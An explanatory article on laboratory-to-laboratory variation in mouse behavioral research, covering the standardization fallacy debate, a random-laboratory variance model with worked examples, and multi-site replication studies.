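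Equipment has produced clearer effects on particular strains. In the 1999 experiment, sandpaper on the rotating rods distorted the scores of C57BL/6J mice far more than those of DBA/2J mice. All three laboratories used it, so it could not explain a disagreement among them, but a laboratory with smooth rods would probably have gotten a different result when comparing the strains. Nigri and colleagues had a similar problem with their video system. Body size was among the measures least affected by the laboratory when people weighed the mice, but among the most affected when the cameras estimated it. Faulty size detection accounted for most of the few cases in which their experiments disagreed about the direction of a strain difference.

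Wahlsten and colleagues returned to the 1999 data in *Different data from different labs* (2003). Nigri and colleagues report that, with the apparatus already matched, Wahlsten's group thought the most conspicuous remaining difference might be the people in contact with the animals. This was a judgment, since the study had not moved any experimenter between sites.

### Rearing site and gut microbes

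A facility may also affect mice after they leave it. In *The rearing environment persistently modulates mouse phenotypes*, Jaric and colleagues (2022) sent C57BL/6J mice from a single breeding cohort to five animal facilities for early life and adolescence, then tested them all in one laboratory. The mice still differed by rearing facility in body weight, behavior and gut microbes. Because the researchers assigned the mice to the facilities, this is good evidence that where a mouse grows up affects its behavior. But the study used only one strain, so it is unclear whether other strains would change in the same way.

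In the 1999 study, however, mice reared at a supplier behaved almost exactly like those reared on site. This is evidence against rearing site as the main reason results differed between Albany, Edmonton and Portland. Rearing site could still have larger effects elsewhere, since a particular supplier and laboratory may happen to be similar in the ways that affect behavior.

Gut microbes are one possible route for such effects. Mice acquire them from their mothers and cage mates, and diet, bedding and temperature influence which ones thrive. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* (Witjes, Boleij and Halffman, 2020) describes C57BL/6 mice from one supplier that had unusually few immune cells of a certain type. Researchers reversed the difference by transplanting feces, which is direct evidence that something in the gut contents caused it.

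In another of their cases, a team tested the same drug three times in the same facility, on mice from the same vendor. Bone density fell in one experiment, rose in another and did not change in the third. The groups of mice had different microbes, which the team considered the most probable explanation. If so, the microbes changed the drug's effect, and that kind of change can lead two laboratories to opposite conclusions. But the team had only observed the difference in microbes, and bone density is very different from behavior on a plus maze. In the experiment by Jaric and colleagues, behavior and microbes both varied with the facility, but so did everything else about the facility, so the microbes may have caused the differences in behavior or merely been another result of the facility.

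### Why a list of causes does not make laboratories equal

Laboratories cannot match some of these factors. Crabbe distinguishes features that another laboratory can copy, such as food and bedding, from those unique to a building, such as its air supply. A person can travel between two laboratories, as Nigri's experimenters did, but cannot work in both at once or in dozens of others. Conditions also change within a single building. The heating and cooling in Mogil's animal rooms kept the temperature steady, but the humidity ranged from below 20% to above 60% over the year, and mice usually pulled their tails out sooner when the humidity was high.

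Other factors are missing from the list because nobody has thought to measure them. *Laboratory environmental factors and pain behavior* calls these "unknown unknowns" and notes that researchers keep identifying new ones. In 2022, for example, a team reported that being near pregnant or nursing females reduces male mice's pain responses. Until then, few laboratories would have had a reason to record whether someone was breeding mice nearby.

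Several factors also act at once, so removing one of them may not bring two laboratories' results closer together. Suppose mice are tested for distance traveled, and a difference in experimenters makes the gap between strains A and B 6 meters larger in one laboratory than in another, while a difference in humidity makes it 5 meters smaller. The laboratories' results then differ by 1 meter, but if they shared an experimenter, the results would differ by 5 meters. Such cancellations are plausible in pain research because stress can increase or reduce pain, depending on its type and severity.

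Testing all combinations of factors soon becomes impractical. Chesler's balanced experiment covered strain and four other factors, which made 96 combinations with two mice in each. Adding another factor with two settings would have left one mouse per combination.

### The case for controlling and reporting known causes

Mogil told McGill University (2014) that the effect of male experimenters was a problem "easily solved by simple changes to experimental procedures." The effect wears off, so a man can sit in the room for a while before he starts testing. Mogil added that published papers should at least state the experimenter's gender.

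The order in which mice are tested can affect the results, but this problem has a known solution. When Mogil's team put each mouse back in its cage after the test, the third and fourth mice from that cage pulled their tails out sooner than the first had. When the team put the tested mice in a separate holding cage, the effect disappeared. The tested mice had probably alerted the others by scent or ultrasonic calls, but separating them worked even though no one knew which. The fourth mouse also needed about 55% more morphine than the first for the same pain relief, so two laboratories that differed only in where they put their tested mice could disagree about an effective dose.

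A more ambitious solution is to automate testing in the cage where the mouse lives. *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* considers this approach and treats the experimenter as an "uncontrollable background factor". Nigri and colleagues cite several studies in which such systems gave more reproducible results. They also cite evidence that the systems still detect differences between laboratories, as expected if the building, the food and the mice's early lives also affect behavior.

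These successes weaken the claim that disagreement between laboratories is beyond anyone's control. Each required someone to discover the cause and then find a remedy that other laboratories could apply. Where there is no remedy, researchers can still report the conditions, but many do not report even the simple ones. Nigri and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 70% of publications omit the time of day when the animals received treatment.

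Better reporting would help people find causes, since they could compare conditions across many studies. Correcting a particular result takes more information. A reader who learns that a man tested both strains knows that the scores may be somewhat high. To adjust the strain difference, the reader would also need to know how much a man's presence affects each strain, which takes an experiment in which men and women test both.

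## What is the standardization fallacy, and is the argument sound?

Würbel argued against standardizing even more strictly, which was the obvious response to the 1999 study *Genetics of mouse behavior*. His one-page letter in Nature Genetics, *Behaviour and the standardization fallacy* (2000), used that study as its example.

### Würbel's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A mouse's behavior depends on both its genes and its environment, so a gene can have different effects in different environments.
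2. An experiment with every condition fixed measures the effect in one environment only.
3. Fixing the conditions also makes the mice within each group more alike, so the experiment can detect smaller differences.
4. Some of the differences it detects will exist only in that environment.
5. Stricter standardization therefore raises the risk of detecting effects with low external validity.

If every laboratory could create the same environment, a result that held only in that environment would still replicate in all of them. The argument therefore explains failed replications only if laboratories cannot fully match one another. Würbel's group made this explicit in later work, saying that each laboratory standardizes to its own staff, rooms and microbes.

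Würbel considers the extreme case of a laboratory that standardizes so perfectly that all mice of a strain behave identically. The standard error would be zero, and even the smallest difference between two strains would be statistically significant. But sixteen identical mice in identical conditions provide no more information than one mouse, so the experiment would be a single case and give no basis for predicting what would happen elsewhere. Real laboratories are far from this extreme, since mice of one inbred strain still vary a good deal under the same conditions.

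Würbel concludes that standardization raises the risk of detecting effects that hold in only one laboratory, not that it makes a given effect less valid. Suppose a knockout mouse travels 3 meters farther than its controls in Portland and no farther anywhere else. A Portland team that tests mice of mixed ages at different hours will probably miss the difference, while a team that standardizes age and testing time will detect and publish it. The effect is equally local in both cases, but the second team is more likely to report it as a general fact about the gene.

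Würbel uses the term "standardization fallacy" to mean pursuing replicability at the expense of external validity. The 1999 study supports the first step of the argument for several behaviors, but it doesn't support the last step because it had no comparison group.

### Fisher's wider basis for inference

The statistician R. A. Fisher had made a related point in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), drawing on field trials at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. Fisher recommended factorial experiments, which vary several factors at once and test their combinations. One reason was that a conclusion about one ingredient has "a wider inductive basis" if the other ingredients have varied (recounted in Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026, *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*). He thought no amount of experimentation with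 the other ingredients held constant could provide this wider basis, and in an earlier text he had called it the most important of three advantages.

Fisher's colleague Frank Yates defined the main effect of a factor as the average of its effects at the two settings of another factor, and the interaction as half the difference between those effects. In the invented example of the three laboratories, strain A traveled 20 meters farther than strain B in X and 5 meters less in Z. If X and Z were two kinds of housing in one experiment, the main effect of strain would be (20 − 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5 meters and the interaction (−5 − 20) ÷ 2 = −12.5 meters. An experimenter who used only the housing from X would report a difference of 20 meters and could not tell that it depended on the housing.

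Splitting the animals between two kinds of housing doesn't make the estimate of the main effect of strain less precise, because every animal contributes to it. The estimate of the strain difference within one kind of housing uses only half the animals, so its standard error is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. A researcher who finds an interaction and wants to know the strain difference in each kind of housing therefore needs more mice.

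Factorial experiments require the experimenter to name and set the factors, which nobody could do for whatever made Edmonton different from Portland. Fisher also addressed this case when discussing trials on several farms, a discussion that Piepho (2026) reviews in *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments*. Fisher called farms an "indefinite" category because their conditions differ but nobody can reproduce them at will. To predict how a treatment will do on other farms, the experimenter regards the tested farms as a random sample and uses the farm-to-farm variation in the treatment's effect as the error. The number of farms then usually matters more than the precision of the trial on each one.

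Fisher saw a use for uniform conditions. One of his basic principles was blocking, in which the experimenter compares treatments within small groups of similar plots, while the groups themselves may differ. An experiment can therefore have both precise comparisons and a wide basis for inference. People overlook this when they treat standardization and variation as opposites.

### The random-laboratory model

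If one treats mouse laboratories as Fisher treated farms, each mouse's score is a sum of five terms:

score = mean + strain + laboratory + strain-by-laboratory interaction + individual error

The laboratory is now a random draw from all the laboratories to which the result should apply. Each strain also has its own random deviation in each laboratory, called the interaction, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_SL. Individual errors have standard deviation σ. *Replicability issues in the analysis of open field behavior* (2002), an early application of this approach to mice, argued that some differences between laboratories are unavoidable and that the statistics should reflect them.

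Suppose one laboratory tests n mice of strain A and n of strain B. As before, the laboratory term cancels when the researchers subtract one average from the other, and so does the mean:

observed difference = true difference + (interaction of A − interaction of B) + (average error of A − average error of B)

The true difference here is the average over all laboratories. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is additive for independent quantities, even when one subtracts them. Each interaction contributes σ²_SL and each average error contributes σ²/n, so

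variance of the observed difference = 2σ²_SL + 2σ²/n

Adding mice reduces only 2σ²/n. With a thousand mice per strain, this term is close to zero, but 2σ²_SL does not shrink. Researchers usually calculate the standard error from the scatter within their own laboratory, which gives √(2σ²/n) and leaves out the interaction.

Suppose σ is 1, σ_SL is 0.5 and n is 16. The interaction contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the variance and the individual errors contribute 2 ÷ 16 = 0.125. The total is 0.625, so the observed difference typically misses the true one by √0.625, or 0.79. The laboratory's own standard error is only √0.125, or 0.35, so its 95% confidence interval extends 0.69 to either side. That is 0.88 times 0.79, and a normally distributed quantity falls within 0.88 standard deviations of its average about 62% of the time. The interval therefore contains the true difference, meaning the effect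 averaged over many laboratories, in about 62% of studies. This percentage is the interval's coverage probability.

If standardization halves σ to 0.5 but does not change σ_SL, the interval shrinks to 0.35 on either side. The typical miss falls only to 0.73, so coverage drops to about 37%.

The interval does have 95% coverage for the strain difference in that particular laboratory. A researcher who wants to know only how more mice would behave in the same rooms, with the same staff, can rely on it. The error is applying it to the strains in general.

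Using more laboratories reduces the variance that comes from differences between laboratories, which using more mice cannot do. If the same 16 mice per strain are split evenly among four laboratories, the variance is 0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.125 = 0.25, and the typical miss falls from 0.79 to 0.50.

### How realistic is the example?

The interactions from the 1999 study can be converted to the scale of this model. Partial omega squared is calculated as if the three laboratories were the only ones of interest, so the variance it implies must be multiplied by 24 ÷ 14 (the number of strain and laboratory combinations divided by the interaction's degrees of freedom). With σ set to 1, σ_SL is about 0.33 for distance traveled, 0.35 for time in the open arms, 0.40 for the response to cocaine and 0.68 for arm entries. With 16 mice per strain, coverage would be about 77% for distance and 50% for arm entries. Estimates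 from only three laboratories are rough, but 0.5 is well within their range.

The study found no significant interaction for alcohol drinking or rearing, and coverage for these behaviors could be much closer to 95%. Würbel's warning therefore applies to some behaviors much more than to others.

The calculation assumes that the interactions and individual errors follow normal distributions and that the researcher knows σ. Estimating σ from 32 mice instead widens the interval slightly and raises the coverage figures by about one percentage point. The model also treats the laboratory as a random draw, although researchers usually run experiments in the laboratory where they work.

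The example also assumes that the two strains' interactions with the laboratory are independent. In the 1999 study, all three genotypes of 129 origin responded unusually strongly to cocaine in Edmonton, so related mice may depart from their expected scores in the same direction. Subtracting one strain's score from the other's cancels the shared part of the departure, which makes a comparison between relatives safer than the example suggests. A knockout and its controls are usually very close relatives, but the effect of a single gene may be so small that even a slight interaction matters.

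### Does standardization cause the problem?

In the model, quadrupling the number of mice has the same effect as halving σ. With 64 mice per strain and σ at 1, coverage again falls to 37%. Yet few people would call testing more mice a fallacy. Anything that makes a laboratory's results more precise will lower coverage if the laboratory ignores the interaction, so the miscalculated interval is a more basic fault than standardization.

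Standardization slightly improves the estimate, reducing the typical error from 0.79 to 0.73. It also makes general differences easier to detect. If strain A exceeds strain B by 1 on average across laboratories, the chance of a significant result in the right direction rises from 65% to 82%. But if the average difference is zero, the chance of a significant result also rises, from 38% to 63%. In comparisons like these, a significant result from the stricter laboratory is weaker evidence of a general difference, because such results are now common even when there is no general difference.

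This supports Würbel's conclusion as he stated it, but not the stronger claim that a standardized experiment gives a worse estimate than a sloppy one. Readers can easily take that claim from the word "fallacy". If the lack of standardization adds only noise, the sloppy experiment gives a slightly worse estimate, and its only advantage is an interval that reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

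The stronger claim can be true if standardization also raises σ_SL. Suppose the difference between two strains depends on the hour of testing. A laboratory that tests every mouse at the same hour measures the strain difference specific to that hour. If it instead tests half of each strain at each of two hours and compares the strains within each hour, it can average the two differences, so the result depends less on either hour. Deliberately varying some conditions in a balanced way within one experiment is called heterogenization.

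If the testing hour accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25 in σ²_SL, testing at two independently chosen hours halves that contribution, so σ²_SL falls to 0.20 and the typical miss falls from 0.79 to 0.72. Halving the laboratory's individual scatter would reduce the typical miss by about as much, but it would lower coverage to 37%, while testing at two hours raises it to 66%. The example is generous, though, because one easily varied factor causes 40% of the interaction. A laboratory gains almost nothing by varying something that has little to do with why laboratories disagree, and only trials can establish which factors are worth varying.

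### The exchange of 2002

Würbel (2002) made the case at greater length in *Behavioral phenotyping enhanced*. He described an animal experiment as a compromise between complexity, which makes it a valid model of the world, and abstraction, which makes it feasible. Textbooks generally favor abstraction. Würbel thought this was especially harmful in studies of traits such as learning, memory and anxiety, which depend strongly on the environment. He recommended systematically varying the animals' genetic and environmental backgrounds instead of "excessive standardization", to check how robust a result is and to find interactions that matter biologically.

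Van der Staay and Steckler defended standardization in the same journal with *The fallacy of behavioral phenotyping without standardisation* (2002), a title that reverses Würbel's charge. The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. In *Behavioural phenotyping of mouse mutants* (2001), van der Staay and Steckler had called genetically engineered mice valuable tools for studying how genes and environment interact. Würbel proposed varying conditions systematically rather than letting them drift, which takes at least as much control as standardization because the experimenter has to set each condition and balance the strains across them.

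The two sides disagree more substantially about when to vary the conditions. A later review from van der Staay's side, *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders*, also recommends varying conditions such as diet, but at a later stage in developing an animal model. Researchers would then run extended replications to find the conditions under which a result no longer holds. These replications may also reveal confounding variables, hidden differences that could have produced the result.

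This order makes good practical sense. A laboratory with few mutants can put all of them into one precise comparison, and if the result later does not replicate under a new diet, the researchers know what they changed. Varying several conditions from the start leaves few animals for each, and the laboratory may use them to test conditions that turn out not to matter.

But the extended replications have to be done to rule out false positives from the initial experiment. In the example above, 63 of 100 comparisons with no average difference would look significant in the stricter laboratory. If only one laboratory ever tests a scarce knockout, no replication follows the initial experiment, so Würbel's proposal to build some variation into that experiment is safer. The order that van der Staay's review recommends has a much smaller disadvantage when a second laboratory is ready to repeat the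 work.

### Artefacts or real effects?

In the 2002 conference paper *Housing matters*, Würbel warned that standardization without systematic variation risks producing "artefacts" specific to one study. His examples were gene knockouts that changed behavior in mice from standard cages but not in mice that had lived in more stimulating housing or been handled when young.

Claire Rampon and colleagues had reported such a case in 2000. Their mice lacked a type of glutamate receptor in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and had memory deficits. Living in an enriched environment overcame the deficits, possibly because nerve cells formed new connections without the missing receptor.

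It would be misleading to call the original deficit an artefact, because Rampon's mice really did remember less in one kind of housing. The scores of the mice that rode around on the sandpapered rods were artefacts in the ordinary sense, since they did not measure balance. It would have been a mistake, though, to say that mice without the receptor have poor memories without mentioning the housing. Würbel recognized such cases in *Behavioral phenotyping enhanced*, where he gave detecting biologically relevant interactions as a reason for varying conditions.

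Both kinds of effect increase σ_SL, so the formula cannot separate them. How a researcher should treat them depends on whether anyone knows the cause. Other laboratories can reproduce housing conditions, so they can test a reported interaction between housing and a gene. "Portland" is indefinite in Fisher's sense, but an interaction with it may also be a real biological effect. Crabbe insisted in an account published by the National Academies that such interactions occur even when nobody can identify their source. But until someone finds the source, other laboratories cannot use the result, and it counts as error in a general claim about the strains. If someone later traces the interaction to humidity, for example, it becomes a finding that others can test.

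Würbel also used "artefact" for a different problem, the effect of barren housing on the mice themselves. Mice reared in barren standard cages develop stereotypies, which are repetitive movements with no apparent purpose. *Housing matters* cites evidence that these are symptoms of a disturbance in the basal ganglia, brain structures that help control movement. If so, the mice used as normal controls are not quite normal. Macrì and Richter (2015), in *The Snark was a Boojum*, add that laboratory mice grow up in quiet and safety and then face injections, new cage mates and other disturbances as adults.

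In a study they describe, data from control mice did not follow a normal distribution, but data from mice exposed to mild stress soon after birth did. That is weak evidence about health, since data from unhealthy animals can also be normally distributed. The stereotypies are a more serious concern, and greater agreement between laboratories would not remove it, because laboratories that all used the same barren cage could agree perfectly about the behavior of slightly abnormal mice.

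### Standardization and harmonization

Würbel's critics and supporters have often used "standardization" both for holding conditions constant within a laboratory and for matching them across laboratories. These need separate names because they can affect different terms in the model. Standardization within a laboratory mainly reduces σ. Harmonization is an attempt to reduce the differences between laboratories, and if it lowers σ_SL, the conclusion changes.

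| Change, with 16 mice per strain | σ_SL | σ | Typical miss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 | 62% |
| Standardization halves σ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 37% |
| Harmonization halves σ_SL | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 83% |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 62% |

For a fixed number of mice, coverage depends only on the ratio of σ_SL to σ. If a shared protocol lowers both by the same proportion, coverage stays the same and the estimate becomes more accurate. Würbel's objection is then a weak argument against the protocol, though the usual interval is still too narrow.

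Standardization within one laboratory is most useful when the results only need to apply there, as when a team is choosing a dose for its own next experiment. It is also useful when strain differences are known to replicate well in other laboratories, as with the stronger preference for alcohol in C57BL/6 mice than in DBA/2 mice. In these cases there is little reason to accept the extra variability that comes with less standardized conditions.

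Harmonization makes strain differences more consistent only if it equalizes a condition to which the strains respond differently. If a larger box makes all mice travel farther by the same amount, giving every laboratory the same size of box won't make the difference between strains more consistent. Gut microbes are a more promising target. Witjes and colleagues describe a proposal by MacPherson and McCoy to standardize the microbes of laboratory mice. If microbes change the effect of a drug, giving every laboratory's mice the same microbes would make that effect vary less between laboratories, provided the laboratories could keep the microbes the same.

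Würbel doubted that closely matching laboratories achieves much. A project report for the 3R Research Foundation Switzerland, which funds alternatives to animal experiments, describes a study in which several laboratories shared only their cage type, enrichment protocol, light phase, test systems and test protocols. Differences between laboratories accounted for an average of 5.2% of the total variance, and differences between repeated experiments for 3.1%. The report takes this to mean that standardization was nearly as good between laboratories as within them, and questions whether stricter matching would help.

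That is reasonable evidence that laboratories can get similar scores without the hundreds of emails of 1999. It is weaker evidence against harmonization, because the laboratories had already matched the cages and tests, which may be what matters most. The 5.2% also does not show how much of the variation came from changes in strain differences. If the laboratories were almost as consistent as repeated experiments, the problem that Würbel wanted to solve was small for those measures. Testing whether closer matching lowers σ_SL would require studies that compare laboratories using shared protocols with laboratories using separate ones.

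A low σ_SL can also result from a shared protocol. Laboratories that follow one protocol are a narrower population than laboratories in general, so they may agree on something that is true only under that protocol. For instance, even if the three laboratories with sandpapered rods had agreed perfectly, riding around on the rod would still not have been a measure of balance.

The choice of species can narrow a whole field in the same way. Macrì and Richter recall a 1949 address in which the psychologist Frank Beach complained that comparative psychologists, who were supposed to study many animals, had come to study mostly one. By the end of the 1940s, about 70% of the articles in the field's main journal were about the Norway rat. Laboratories that all tested rats could check one another's results, but their agreement didn't show whether those results held for any other animal.

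## When do different laboratories get the same results?

Several groups have compared laboratories since 1999, and many of their results agreed across laboratories. How well they agreed depends partly on the standard used. Two laboratories can both find that strain A is more active than strain B but disagree about how much more active. Laboratories are also much more likely to agree on the direction of a difference when the difference is large.

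The random-laboratory model can estimate how much agreement depends on the size of the true difference between strains. With the values used above (σ_SL of 0.5, σ of 1 and 16 mice per strain), a laboratory's estimate is typically off by 0.79. If the true difference is 2, about 99% of laboratories will get its direction right. If it is 0.5, only 74% will, and two laboratories will agree on the direction about 61% of the time. The laboratories are equally dissimilar in both cases, so agreement about a large effect is weak evidence that they have become more alike.

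### Strain differences across decades

The longest record of agreement comes from laboratories that did not try to match one another's food, cages or equipment. Wahlsten, Bachmanov and colleagues (2006), in *Stability of inbred mouse strain differences in behavior and brain size*, compared recent data with experiments from 30 to 50 years earlier. For alcohol preference and locomotor activity, most correlations between the strain averages of different studies were between .85 and .98, at least as high as those for brain weight. Recent studies correlated no better with one another than older ones did, so there was no sign that modern methods had improved agreement.

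Two studies can correlate highly and still disagree about particular strains. If strain averages follow a normal distribution, two randomly chosen strains will rank in opposite orders in the two studies about 6% of the time at a correlation of .98, 18% at .85, and 33% at .5, which is roughly the best correlation one could expect for open-arm time in the 1999 study. A correlation also doesn't reflect differences in scale. It would still be 1 if every strain traveled twice as far in one study as in the other.

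Results from the elevated plus maze were much less consistent. Wahlsten and colleagues report that strain averages often differed dramatically between laboratories, and even within one laboratory after it moved to another site at its university. They found no strain that was unusually stable across a wide range of measures, so researchers cannot avoid the problem by choosing a robust strain. The choice of test matters more than the choice of strain. *Different data from different labs* had reached the same conclusion from the 1999 data.

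Shared protocols had some success too. In a European program called EUMORPHIA, five research centers in France, Germany, Italy and the UK tested four inbred strains using the same written procedures. The seven tests included the open field, the rotating rod, grip strength and a measure of how much a faint sound reduces a mouse's startle at a louder one. *Reliability, robustness, and reproducibility in mouse behavioral phenotyping* (Mandillo, Tucci and colleagues, 2008) reports reproducible results for "a number of" the measures and identifies several uncontrolled variables that could distort the comparisons.

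In 2006, Lars Lewejohann's group published a study that compared housing conditions instead of strains. Six people in two laboratories tested mice from enriched and unstructured cages. Plus-maze scores differed between laboratories and experimenters, but the effect of housing was consistent overall. Most of the disagreement was therefore a laboratory effect. According to Nigri and colleagues, the group concluded that experimenters and laboratories do not seriously threaten reliability with appropriate standardization and suitable controls. Two laboratories are limited evidence for such a general conclusion.

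The laboratories in the Swiss study of cage enrichment had little in common besides their cages, light phase and tests. The study found strain-by-laboratory interactions in many measures, but most of these interactions changed the size of a strain difference rather than its direction.

### Local protocols against a harmonized one

*Systematic assessment of the replicability and generalizability of preclinical findings* (Arroyo-Araujo, Voelkl and colleagues, 2022) compared laboratories that shared a protocol with laboratories that did not, which none of the studies above did. Seven university and company laboratories in Europe, Israel and the United States measured how far C57BL/6J mice traveled in 15 minutes in an open field after an injection of either a drug or a harmless liquid. Because there was only one strain, the relevant interaction was between drug and laboratory, which has the same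 role in the model as a strain-by-laboratory interaction. A drug-by-laboratory interaction means that the drug's effect changes from one laboratory to another.

In the first stage, the laboratories matched little more than the strain, age, drug and outcome measure. Otherwise, each followed its own protocol. The arenas were round or square and white, gray or black, and their lighting ranged from 20 to 350 lux.

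About a year later, the laboratories harmonized more than a dozen conditions. They kept three mice to a cage, picked them up by the tail once a week, gave them 60 minutes to get used to the test room and tested them in square white arenas at 50 lux. A woman ran the tests at every site. Each laboratory also repeated its local protocol as a comparison group, which the 1999 study had lacked. The drug was MK-801, which blocks a type of glutamate receptor and makes mice more active.

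| Source of variance | Local protocols | Harmonized protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-by-laboratory interaction | 0.042 (29%) | 0.006 (8%) |
| Laboratory | 0.054 (38%) | 0.016 (19%) |
| Scatter among mice in one laboratory | 0.048 (33%) | 0.063 (74%) |
| Total | 0.144 | 0.086 |

These are variances of the natural logarithm of distance. Harmonization sharply lowered the interaction (σ_SL) but did not lower the scatter within laboratories (σ). In the model, both accuracy and coverage improve in this case.

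For a single study with 12 mice per group, the typical error and the reliability of the confidence interval can be calculated by putting these variances into the formula from the random-laboratory model. A laboratory using its own protocol would typically misjudge the drug's effect by a factor of about 1.35, and its 95% confidence interval would contain the average effect only about 44% of the time. With the harmonized protocol, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.16, and the interval would contain the average effect about 80% of the time. In the harmonized case, however, this is the average effect under that protocol, which may differ from the average across laboratories in general.

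All seven laboratories found that the drug increased activity, whichever protocol they used. Harmonization brought their estimates of the size of the increase closer together, an improvement that counting significant results alone would have missed.

With only seven laboratories, any variance estimate is rough. But the interaction under local protocols was also large in the first stage (0.034), so the high starting value was probably not due to chance. In a second group of mice, tested under the harmonized protocol but with two light levels and two testing times, the interaction was 0.011. This is nearly twice the table's value for the harmonized protocol but still about a quarter of its value for local protocols.

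The repeated local tests also showed that each laboratory's characteristic results were stable from year to year. The year of testing accounted for almost none of the variance, and year-to-year changes in the drug's effect accounted for about 1%.

Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues stress that the remaining differences between laboratories were considerable. The mice still came from different suppliers, and some sites recorded movement with infrared beams while others used video. Because the laboratories changed so many conditions at once, nobody can tell which changes helped. The participating researchers were also unusually interested in data quality, so their local protocols may have been better than most. Other laboratories might gain more from harmonization, or they might follow the shared protocol less carefully.

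This is nevertheless the best evidence on the question. For this drug and this test, matching conditions across laboratories made the results agree much better, which counts against the doubts about close matching held by Würbel, who co-wrote the paper.

### Training every mouse to the same criterion

The most impressive agreement comes from a very different kind of test. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups that study decision-making, trained mice in seven laboratories in three countries. Each mouse faced a screen with its head held still. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right, and the mouse earned a drop of sugar water for turning a small steering wheel to move the pattern to the center. The task was harder when the pattern was faint.

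Software ran the training. It began with high-contrast patterns and added fainter ones as the mouse improved. A mouse counted as proficient when it met three criteria in three consecutive sessions: it did not favor one side too strongly, it could see patterns of reasonably low contrast, and it made few mistakes on easy ones. Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, report that 140 of the 206 mice that started training reached this point. (The often-quoted figure of 101 mice comes from an earlier version, International Brain Laboratory's *A standardized and reproducible method to measure decision-making in mice*.)

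Among proficient mice, accuracy on easy trials, sensitivity to contrast and side preference did not differ significantly between laboratories. The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, to predict a mouse's laboratory from these three measures. It was correct 12% of the time, compared with 11% when the labels were shuffled. To check that the method could work, the researchers added the laboratory's time zone, and the classifier then did better than chance.

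In a harder version of the task, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, and the favored side changed without warning every 20 to 100 trials. Mice that had learned this used their recent experience when they could not see a pattern. Their choices shifted on average by 28.5 percentage points between left-favoring and right-favoring periods, and this shift did not differ significantly between laboratories either.

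Training mice to a criterion makes laboratories more likely to agree than giving them a short test does. In the open field, each mouse gets one score from its first few minutes in a strange place, and every score counts. In this study, a mouse that performed badly kept training until it performed well, and the researchers left it out of the comparison if it never did. They then compared laboratories on the same measures they had used to decide which mice were ready, which probably made the differences between laboratories smaller.

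The laboratories differed significantly in how long training took. Mice needed 18 days on average, with a range of 3 to 59. The middle half of training times spanned 8 days in one laboratory and 22 in another. Researchers using this task to study learning would have gotten different results in different laboratories, as users of the plus maze did.

Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues checked whether their criteria for proficiency had produced the agreement between laboratories. They repeated the analysis with a looser rule that required only 80% correct answers on easy trials, and the classifier still could not identify the laboratory, even though mice no longer had to meet a standard for contrast or side preference. The first three sessions of the harder task gave a similar result. These checks make it unlikely that selection explains all of the agreement. However, the time per trial and the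 number of trials per session, which were not criteria for proficiency, did differ between laboratories, although the difference in the number of trials was due to one site.

All the mice were C57BL/6J, so the study measured laboratory effects but could not compare strains. It was stricter than most tests in this literature in one respect, because laboratories had to get the same scores and not merely the same differences between strains. However, differences between strains in learning the task might still vary across laboratories, which the study did not test.

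The researchers suspect that differences in the laboratories' experience with mice and vision research affected how fast the mice learned. *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents* suggests differences in routine handling and in the animals' personalities. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group tested its own explanation.

### Testing mice where they live

Automated home cages remove the need to test mice in an unfamiliar arena. The IntelliCage is a large cage where up to 16 mice live together, with a drinking place in each corner. Every mouse carries a chip under its skin, so an antenna can identify it when it enters a corner. In a simple learning test, each mouse has to learn which one corner lets it open the doors to the water by poking its nose at a sensor. The system records visits, pokes and licks day and night, for weeks or months if necessary.

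*General Instructions for Using the IntelliCage with Mice* (Kahnau, 2026) cites two studies, one by Endo and colleagues and one by Krackow and colleagues, that compared several strains in IntelliCages in different laboratories. The strain differences were consistent, and the researchers detected no strain-by-laboratory interaction. This result is encouraging because it concerns the interaction directly, but failing to detect an interaction is weaker evidence than showing that it is small. There is also no matching test of the same strains in the same laboratories with ordinary apparatus for comparison.

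Other automated studies support this. *Reproducibility via coordinated standardization* describes how three facilities tested rats without the gene Shank2, which are used as a model of autism, in identical observation chambers with automated video scoring. The facilities also standardized other details, including what counted as a turn when people scored behavior by hand. Nigri and colleagues mention another study, in which measures of how mice time their actions were reproducible across laboratories.

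Lewejohann, Stiedl and colleagues (2026), in *Home cage-based phenotyping in rodents*, make the general case for monitoring animals in their home cages. An unfamiliar arena and human handling both cause stress, and a test of a few minutes covers only a small part of the animal's day. Long recordings can also reveal influences that researchers would mistake for something else in a short test. One of the studies they introduce followed mice for 18 months and found that activity changed with the weekly cage cleaning. Two laboratories that tested on different days after cleaning could therefore get different scores.

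Automation does not by itself make measurements comparable. Another of those studies compared hand scoring of mouse grooming with two programs that measure its duration. One program agreed well with hand scoring on total duration but less well on when each bout began and ended, and the other overestimated grooming when there was little of it. Two laboratories using different software could therefore get different results from the same videos.

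### Recent disagreements

In Germany, Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues (2025) extended the question to insects in *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*. They had three laboratories repeat three experiments, each on a different species and each with a previously reported significant result. One tested whether hungry sawfly larvae move more and play dead for less time than fed ones. Another tested whether green and brown grasshoppers prefer to sit on patches of their own color, and the third tested which habitat flour beetles and their larvae choose.

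The laboratories reproduced the statistical result in 83% of the replicate insect experiments but the size of the effect in only 66%. This gap would be expected if laboratories change the size of effects more often than their direction. Insects do not know their handlers, and no caretaker chooses their cage mates, so some of the causes proposed for mice cannot apply to them. Others can, such as differences in food, which each laboratory bought, grew or picked locally.

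When five laboratories gave mice the psychedelic drug psilocybin, its acute effects were robust across the sites, but its later effects were inconsistent. The later effects may have been smaller, or they may have depended more on what happened to the mice in the hours after the test, which laboratories control less closely than the test itself.

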